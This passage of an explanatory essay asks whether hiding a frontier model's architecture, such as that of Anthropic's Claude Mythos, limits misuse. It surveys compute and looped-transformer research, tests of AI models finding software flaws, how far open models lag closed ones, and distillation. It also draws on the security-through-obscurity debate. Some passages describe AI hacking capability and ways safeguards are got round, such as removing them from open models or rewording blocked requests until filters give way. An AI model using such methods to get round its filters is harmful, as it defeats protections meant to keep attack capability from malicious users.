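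The table applies this rule to Gomez's training script and to a large model invented for illustration, because Anthropic has not published these figures for Mythos. The training times assume the speed that *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) reports for training the looped model Huginn on 4,096 chips of the US supercomputer Frontier.

| | OpenMythos script | Illustrative large model |
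|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 3 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 billion | 15 trillion |
| Operations | 5.4 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Time on 4,096 Frontier chips | about 40 minutes | about 7 months |

The large model needs roughly 8,000 times as much compute. The figure for OpenMythos is approximate because it leaves out looping, which increases compute, and the mixture of experts, which reduces it. Correcting for both could change the ratio several-fold, but the gap would still be very large.

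A good architecture can also fail in training. Geiping and colleagues started training Huginn three times. In the first, the network gave every token in a text the same hidden state. In the second, it learned to ignore the loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. For the third, they changed how the network rescales its hidden states and lowered the learning rate, and the training worked. Someone who knew only that Huginn was a looped transformer could easily have repeated the first two attempts.

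### Where past improvements came from

Researchers measure an improvement by how much compute it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with half the operations gives a twofold saving. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared hundreds of models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That adds up to a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

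This figure covers every kind of improvement, including better data. It also rests on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he describes Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the saving. They removed features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features made less than a twofold difference. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced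 the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The switch to transformers saved more as the networks grew. When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they got a total saving of 3,360-fold, made up of three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
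- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text
- about 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including mixtures of experts

Only the first, which dates from 2017, and part of the last come from architecture. The total is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the team had to extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and an earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold.

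Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may have mattered more than architecture in recent years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe, including the architecture and training settings, and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the training compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

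These gains overlap too. Patel and Han report that the newest recipe and data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. They also warn that their largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Small models have little room to store information, so they may benefit more than larger models from carefully chosen text.

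In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for advantages that particular companies keep to themselves. They analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They used statistics to split each score into the effects of compute, release date, developer and factors specific to the model. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first year of the data, and 88% of the performance of the best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

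Some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But this figure includes differences in data, fine-tuning and engineering, so it doesn't measure the effect of a secret architecture. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same company, even after allowing for their release dates, so a company that had found a good method evidently did not get the same benefit from it every time.

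They also found that ten times as much compute raised the logarithm of a model's odds of answering correctly by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. By the same relation, an architecture that halved the compute needed would raise a score of 50% to about 56% on an unchanged compute budget.

None of these studies measures the effect of reinforcement learning well, although Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to models that reason at length was worth as much as ten times more compute in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict text. That gain came from a change in training methods that developers can apply to many architectures.

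### What looping adds at equal compute

The loop is the central guess in OpenMythos, and researchers have now measured its value directly. A fair comparison must use equal compute, because a looped model does more computation than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, made 32 passes on average during training, which took about as much compute as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. Yet its results roughly matched those of OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that needed about two-thirds as much compute. Huginn did much better on school mathematics problems, scoring about 33% against 6%, but Geiping and colleagues had deliberately included a lot of mathematics and code in its training data. They also call their data mixture largely untested, so Huginn's results don't isolate the effect of looping.

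Later developers used fewer passes. ByteDance's Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Their developers began training with eight passes and then switched to four. The model described in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report, uses two. Its developers found that more passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

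The Nanbeige model scored far higher than its predecessor, but the developers had also improved its training data. The score on MMLU-Pro, which they class as a test of knowledge, rose from 47.6 to 63.8. Looping does little to help a network store more facts, so much of that rise probably came from the data.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models given the same training time. Its largest model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, uses two billion of them per token and runs each layer twice. After about 600 billion training tokens, Loopie overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters. It performed about 1.4 times as many operations per token, but storing fewer layers freed memory on the chips and let them work more efficiently. The result therefore shows an advantage at equal training time, not at an equal number of operations.

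| Model | Parameters | Passes | Comparison with ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | About level with OLMo-7B, using about 1.5 times the compute |
| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | Matches larger models on reasoning, but with extra compute per token |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 2 | Better than a 30-billion-parameter model at equal training time |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion, not counting the token tables | 2 | Better than its predecessor, but with better data too |

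The most careful comparison is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other groups. They matched looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models on operations per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts. In one twelve-layer network, they ran the middle six layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they reduced the hidden dimension from 1,280 to 1,056. They replaced the lost parameters by increasing the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288.

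Two passes gave the lowest prediction error:

| Passes through the middle layers | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loop) | 1.9445 |
| 2 | 1.9257 |
| 3 | 1.9385 |
| 4 | 1.9360 |

The team then trained models with up to 54 billion parameters. At a budget of 10^20 operations, looping saved 7% to 10% of the training compute, and at 10^21 it saved 15% to 18%. If looping saved 18% for the illustrative large model, training would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations instead of 4.5 × 10^24. That would still be nearly 7,000 times as many as Gomez's script.

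Adding passes eventually stops helping because each one uses compute that could have gone into a wider network or more training text, and because repeating a layer adds less than a new layer would. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that looped networks performed worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. Their looped networks had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, whereas the *SMELT* team made up the difference with extra experts, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that four passes were equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks, or about 2.5 when the network carried several parallel versions of the hidden state between passes.

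Better designs may make more passes worthwhile. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden states grow too large over many passes and that a router shared by all passes keeps choosing nearly the same experts, although Gomez expected the changing hidden state to lead the router to different ones. The researchers gave each pass its own router, limited how much each layer could add to the hidden state and fed the original input back in. With these changes, their 700-million-parameter model did best with five passes at nearly equal compute. Its perplexity fell from 18.36 to 16.54, but its average benchmark score rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%.

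It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from repetition itself, because developers usually change a network's width and number of experts when they add a loop. *LoopTitan* (2026) included a control network that did not reuse its parameters. In one comparison after 20 billion training tokens, the control had an error of 0.9171 and the looped network 0.9181, a difference within the noise. Both errors were lower than the standard network's 0.9263, so the new shape accounted for the improvement in that case. Results varied with the training method.

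Looping can have benefits that don't show up in these error measurements. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that a looped model needed 1.3 to 2.5 times as many output tokens on multi-step tasks with one pass as with four. Two passes gave 42% to 86% of the score improvement that four gave, while total computation rose by at most 25%. Looped models can also learn from less text. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), two-pass models reached the same prediction error as ordinary ones with less total compute when both were trained on far more text than their size required.

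These measurements fit Raschka's view that GPT-6 Astra's performance comes mainly from its training recipe and data, even if the model uses looping. This is a judgement based on public research, since OpenAI has not released the model's weights or published an experiment that removes the loop.

### When a secret architecture could matter

The history of the transformer is the best argument that a secret architecture could make a large difference. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers estimated that transformers were 352 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets. If a company secretly found an equally large improvement on today's transformers, someone who learned the design could train the equivalent of the illustrative large model with about 1.3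 × 10^22 operations, only about 24 times the compute for Gomez's script.

Outsiders might also struggle to find such a design themselves. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an architecture can look unimpressive in small experiments and become valuable only at large scale. Looping shows this to a lesser degree, as its saving in *SMELT* roughly doubled when the budget grew tenfold. The small OpenMythos training runs could therefore understate how much the design would help in a much larger model.

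Compute savings may not capture an architecture's full value either. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. Companies may also be changing their architectures more than they did a few years ago. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data has driven most improvements, but he sees signs that other advances are starting to contribute more. One of his examples is DeepSeek's multi-latent attention, which Gomez includes in OpenMythos.

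But even if Mythos contained a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, OpenMythos would not reveal more about it. Gomez assembled his design from published research, so if he is right about Mythos, its main components are already public. If his design were confirmed, developers would learn which components to combine, but judging by the measured savings from looping, this would probably reduce their training costs only modestly. If Mythos's abilities instead come from an architectural idea that Anthropic has never published, OpenMythos probably doesn't contain it.

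## Can others reach the same dangerous capability without knowing the design?

Hiding a model's design protects people only if others can't get the same dangerous capability without it. For Claude Mythos, that capability is finding flaws in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use those flaws to attack. Someone could pursue it without knowing the closed model's architecture by getting more out of models already on sale, waiting for other developers to catch up, or training a model on a closed model's replies.

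### Existing models with better tools

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described some of the flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a related system. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE uses AI to find such flaws, tested whether cheaper models could recognise them.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, with some background, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found it, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder: GPT-OSS-120b worked it out completely and Kimi K2 partly, but most of the others missed its main cause, and Qwen3 32B judged the code secure.

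To test for false alarms, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly found no flaw in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw every time. In a search of FreeBSD's core, which has about 35,000 files, a model that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce 700 false alarms.

Sceptics drew stronger conclusions from the experiment than it supported. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, counted it twice, because he also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive describing the same test as if it were a separate finding. A reader's comment on the article quotes Fort's own warning that the results are "an upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

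Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, ran a harder test. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 whole files. Each model divided a file into chunks, and separate agents then examined one chunk each. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the security library wolfSSL, though both came close.

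A third company, Semgrep, tested the objection that recognising a flaw in selected code is much easier than finding it. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it ran five models eight times on each whole file. None found either flaw reliably. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function containing the flaw. The table counts the runs in which a model gave the flaw as its main finding and explained much of it.

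| What the model received | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file, divided up by the model (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Only the function with the flaw (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time it read the whole file at once, but found it every time it worked through the file in chunks. The comparison is rough because the companies used different prompts and scoring, but it suggests that good tools can compensate for many of a model's limitations. Even so, both companies started with a file they knew contained a flaw.

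*System Over Model* describes a second experiment, in which Fort dropped this advantage. A simple program sent every file in the core of FreeBSD to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, and then had the model recheck its findings. Hundreds of candidate bugs remained. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory error when Fort published. Using the models for all his experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

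So cheap models can find unknown flaws without anyone telling them where to look, provided that someone competent sorts through the results. But the simple program reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found in 2025.

These tests provide little evidence about exploit writing. Vidoc did not try to write any exploits. Fort asked his models how they would use the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle, and he did not check whether their alternatives worked. Mythos's lead is clearest in exploit writing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

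### Results on real software

Organisations that used Mythos on their own code reported very different results. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool cURL, received a scan that someone else had run for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

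SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later cURL release fixed 18 more flaws, which a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. At least the 25-year-old one was already in the code when Mythos examined it, so cURL having few flaws left may not fully explain the scan's results.

Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them during work on a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla had also just built a system that directed models to particular files, made them produce a working test for each suspected bug and removed duplicates. Mozilla had already found many serious flaws by using an early version of this system with Opus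 4.6, so Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of the increase.

The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in May, up from its usual five or so, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They came from a scan of more than 130 products, according to the company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). But the company had tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos, so the total doesn't show what Mythos contributed.

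None of these organisations ran an older model on the same code with the same tools and budget, as a fair comparison would require. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so part of the increase could come from people searching more, and concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

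Keeping a model's design secret does little to stop someone who wants to find flaws, because models already on sale can do much of that work. But in spring 2026, public models were well behind Mythos at writing exploits. Secrecy could help preserve that lead, but only if the lead came from the design and not from data, training or scale. No published experiment separates these causes.

### Progress by other developers

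Anthropic expected others to catch up, writing that it wanted to let defenders secure important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". OpenAI was already close. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Unless OpenAI had learned Anthropic's design, it developed this ability independently.

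Open models matter more for misuse, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Researchers usually express their distance from closed models as a lag:

lag = (date an open model reached a score) − (date a closed model first reached it)

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months open models lag behind frontier models in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. During most of 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

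Researchers can also work out a lag from the rate of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length has doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models. If closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

By September 2026, open models' lag behind closed models was close to Epoch AI's average of four months on its general capability index, which Mozilla also cites. The length of tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, so the lag would shrink if both trends continued.

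Such trends can mislead. Dborin (2026) showed this with a deliberately absurd forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On one popular index, open models' lag behind closed ones was shrinking so steadily that extending the trend in a straight line put the lag at zero on that date. But when he averaged 18 benchmarks, the lag had stayed at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

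The choice of benchmark matters because every benchmark belongs to a particular era, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Once closed models approach the maximum score on a test, open models can match their scores even if they remain far behind on harder work. Open models seem to lag further behind on hacking than they do in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking skills.

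| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla, September 2026 | General capability index | 4 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
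| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier scores of closed models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Uren (June 2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. Tests of the next major open model only partly supported this claim. In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never produced an exploit that gave an attacker full control, whereas the leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

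These lags set a rough upper limit on how long a secret design can delay others. If open developers match a closed model after four to seven months without knowing its design, knowing it could have saved them at most those months, and probably much less, because they would still have had to train a model. A company that keeps a finished model to itself before release has a longer lead than the lag suggests. The limit also applies only to models that others have already matched. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump of April 2026, and a design that was unusually hard to rediscover could delay them for longer.

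### Training on a closed model's replies

Some of this catching up may not be independent, because developers may have distilled closed models. Distillation adjusts the new model's weights to make the closed model's replies more likely. For one reply, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the reply, and p is the probability that the new model gives that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula depends on the closed model's architecture. If Mythos is looped, a developer could still train an ordinary transformer on its replies. The closed model's logits would provide more information, but the text is enough.

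In 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. The article includes no response from Moonshot and no figure for how many outputs it allegedly collected.

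The dates limit how much of what Kratsios describes could have happened. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had by then been on general sale for a total of less than three weeks. That is long enough for developers to collect a model's replies and use them in the last stages of training, but Fable is unlikely to have supplied most of Kimi K3's abilities. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which had been available for longer.

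According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's uneven results lend some support to the accusation. It scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures that Mozilla says come mostly from the vendors. On exploit writing, it scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading US models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who distilled Claude would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few exploits.

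However, a developer that never distilled anything could show the same pattern by putting less effort into exploit writing. The two tests also differ in difficulty. Scores near 88 leave little room for the best models to pull ahead, while the exploit benchmark still separates them clearly. The results are therefore weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable, and they don't show how much it gained if it did.

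If the explanation is right, the classifiers kept exploit writing out of the training data, and the secrecy of Fable's architecture made no difference. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to vetted organisations would have had a similar effect to the classifiers, since outsiders can't train on replies they never receive. A company worried about distillation therefore has reason to control who uses its model and which requests it answers, but hiding the number of layers or passes would not help.

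## Does the rule against security through obscurity apply to AI models?

Security engineers have an old rule against *security through obscurity*, which means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. The rule comes from military codes, where it works because a secret key can protect a message even if the attacker knows how the code works. Applied to AI, the rule would mean that hiding a model's architecture doesn't keep anyone safe, but whether it applies depends on what a company wants to prevent.

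### Codes and their keys

The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article about how armies should encode their orders. Every code has a *system*, or general method, and a *key*, the setting that sender and receiver agree on. Julius Caesar's system, for example, was to replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and his key was the number of places.

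Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military code. The second is that the system must not need secrecy, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy gets hold of it. The third is that officers must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. The French army used a code dictionary, and if many officers had carried it, the enemy could have captured a copy in any battle. The need for secrecy therefore more or less limited coded messages to the top commanders. Officers can agree on a new key much faster than an army can replace every copy of a lost codebook. Even so, Kerckhoffs warned against counting on this in a long campaign.

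Kerckhoffs also blamed poor codes on a lack of study. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded message reached the French war ministry when the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer broke the code within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a system that it could teach openly in its military schools. Officers who had learned to break codes would make fewer of the mistakes that give away a key.

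Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), built the same assumption into the mathematics of codes. He answered the objection that an enemy often doesn't know the system by saying that the enemy will probably find it out eventually. He also pointed out that an unknown system can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker knows only that a message uses one of three equally likely types of code, that uncertainty amounts to log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. A code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, or 88 bits, so hiding the type of code adds very little.

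Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in a 1975 paper, excerpted in Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017). Under their principle of *open design*, a system's protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

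The rule doesn't require engineers to publish a design, only to build a system that would stay secure if the design leaked. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder mention that some people, especially in military security, accept this but would still keep the design secret. Secrecy can make a break-in harder and, above all, more likely to be detected, which is the case for using obscurity as one layer of protection among several.

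### When openness helps both sides equally

Attackers can study a published design too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson of Cambridge University considered software in which defenders and attackers are both looking for flaws, and worked out when the benefits of openness to each side cancel out.

Suppose random testing triggers flaw number i at a rate of ε_i per hour. The chance that the flaw is still undiscovered after t hours is exp(−ε_i·t). If defenders fix every flaw they find, the remaining flaws together appear at the rate

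E(t) = Σ ε_i·exp(−ε_i·t)

Large programs contain a few flaws that are easy to trigger and many that are very hard to trigger. Anderson's appendix shows that, over a wide range, the number of flaws with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

E(t) ≈ ∫ ε·(K/ε)·exp(−ε·t) dε = K/t

If K is 1, then after 10,000 hours of testing an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw.

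Suppose that people who can't read the source code take λ times as long to find a flaw. If neither side can read it, the defenders' t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours with the code, which leaves more flaws and raises the rate to λK/t. But the attackers are also λ times slower, which brings the rate back down to K/t. Anderson's later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software, and the table uses 4.

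| Who can read the source code | Rate at which attackers find flaws | After 10,000 hours of testing, with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | K/t | one per 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | K/t | one per 10,000 hours |
| Only defenders | K/(λt) | one per 40,000 hours |
| Only attackers | λK/t | one per 2,500 hours |

A company that hides its code wants to be the only one who can read it. Anderson expected this advantage to fade. A few dozen employees may test a large product with the source code, but tens of thousands of outside users then test it without the code. Even if λ is 100, the outsiders soon do most of the useful testing, and they lack the source code just as attackers do.

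The result holds only if the program has many independent flaws, people find them at random and defenders fix them immediately. Anderson lists many ways in which real systems differ:

- **Slow repairs:** IBM typically fixed a flaw in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported it, and many customers put off installing updates. Openness helps attackers during such delays.
- **Related flaws:** For about 20 years, few outsiders studied the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective.
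- **Reluctant companies:** Some companies repaired flaws only after bad publicity. One spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. In such cases, the threat of disclosure helps defenders.
- **Very rare flaws:** Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so they have only a 0.1% chance of having fixed that one.

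This framework applies best to the software around an AI model, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. It doesn't cover a rival company that wants to train a similar model, because the rival isn't looking for a flaw.

### When a secret stays secret

The legal scholar Swire (2004) compared computer security with other kinds of secrecy in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. In his mailing list announcement, *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, he wrote that computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He wanted to explain how both could be right.

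Swire rated the factors that make hiding information useful as high or low, without giving them numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. An army gains by hiding the location of its landmines, since outsiders can teach it little about them. Programmers can learn a lot from outsiders who find flaws in their code, and would struggle to keep those flaws secret anyway.

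A secret is less likely to survive the more often it is attacked. If each attempt reveals the secret with probability p, the secret survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, its chance of surviving is 90% after ten attempts but only 0.004% after a thousand. Someone attacking software over the internet can easily make thousands of attempts, whereas an army can't cross a minefield that many times.

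Aitel (2004), replying on the same mailing list, rejected Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security don't differ in principle. He asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, or stolen his chair. A stolen chair is easier to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. The objection also matters for keys, because people replace a key only if they know someone has taken it.

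### Protecting a model that already exists

The rule fits quite well when a company wants to stop thieves from copying its model or outsiders from using it without permission. The architecture corresponds to the system, and the weights and access credentials correspond to the key.

The weights are also easier to guard than the architecture. At two bytes per parameter, the largest OpenMythos configuration would fill about two terabytes. A company can keep a file that large on a limited number of machines and watch for large transfers. A description of the architecture fits on a few pages, and many of the engineers who train and run the model need to know it. They take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Kerckhoffs objected to the code dictionary because it, too, would have required too many people to keep a secret.

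But the weights are an imperfect key. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people often forget Kerckhoffs's requirement that users can change the key. A company can cancel a leaked password in minutes, but training a new model doesn't disable a stolen copy of the old one, which stays useful to whoever has it until they find something better. The company may not even notice the theft, as Aitel's comparison suggests.

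This is a reason to guard the weights more carefully, but not to rely on a hidden architecture as a backup. A thief with the weights file already has most of the architecture, so secrecy might at best delay them if the design is highly unusual.

Hiding how the filters work gives similarly limited protection. Anyone with an account can keep rewording a blocked request and learn from each refusal. But someone who doesn't know how the filters work needs more attempts, which gives the company more chances to notice the suspicious requests and close the account. Saltzer and Schroeder mention this advantage in their footnote.

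### Preventing others from building one

The comparison with codes doesn't hold if the company wants to stop others from training a similar model. A rival can train one without the company's passwords or weights, so there is no key to protect. The design is part of what the company wants to keep from others, as with a weapon.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed US nuclear weapons, tested the value of secrecy about bomb design in 1964 by seeing whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified information. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* reports that the laboratory chose David Pipkorn and David Dobson, two physicists with recent doctorates. Robert Selden took over when Pipkorn left. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work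 lasted until spring 1967.

A State Department announcement described the result as a workable design. According to the National Security Archive, the physicists believed their fission bomb was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. The physicists had used only public information, but the laboratory marked the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, Dobson and colleagues, 1967) as restricted. Officials evidently thought combining public facts could produce something worth keeping secret.

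Gomez did something similar when he assembled OpenMythos from published research. But the laboratory's experts could judge the physicists' design because they knew how real bombs worked, while nobody outside Anthropic can check Gomez's guess. A second difference is that an AI architecture, like the hydrogen bomb, needs testing. The first attempts to train the looped model Huginn, for example, failed.

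*Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), a blog post on nuclear history, emphasises that the physicists never built their bomb. They would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the *fissile material* that sustains the explosion. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) calls access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, but still recommends the utmost caution in releasing designs. Secrecy about designs adds a second barrier, which is useful if the first might fail.

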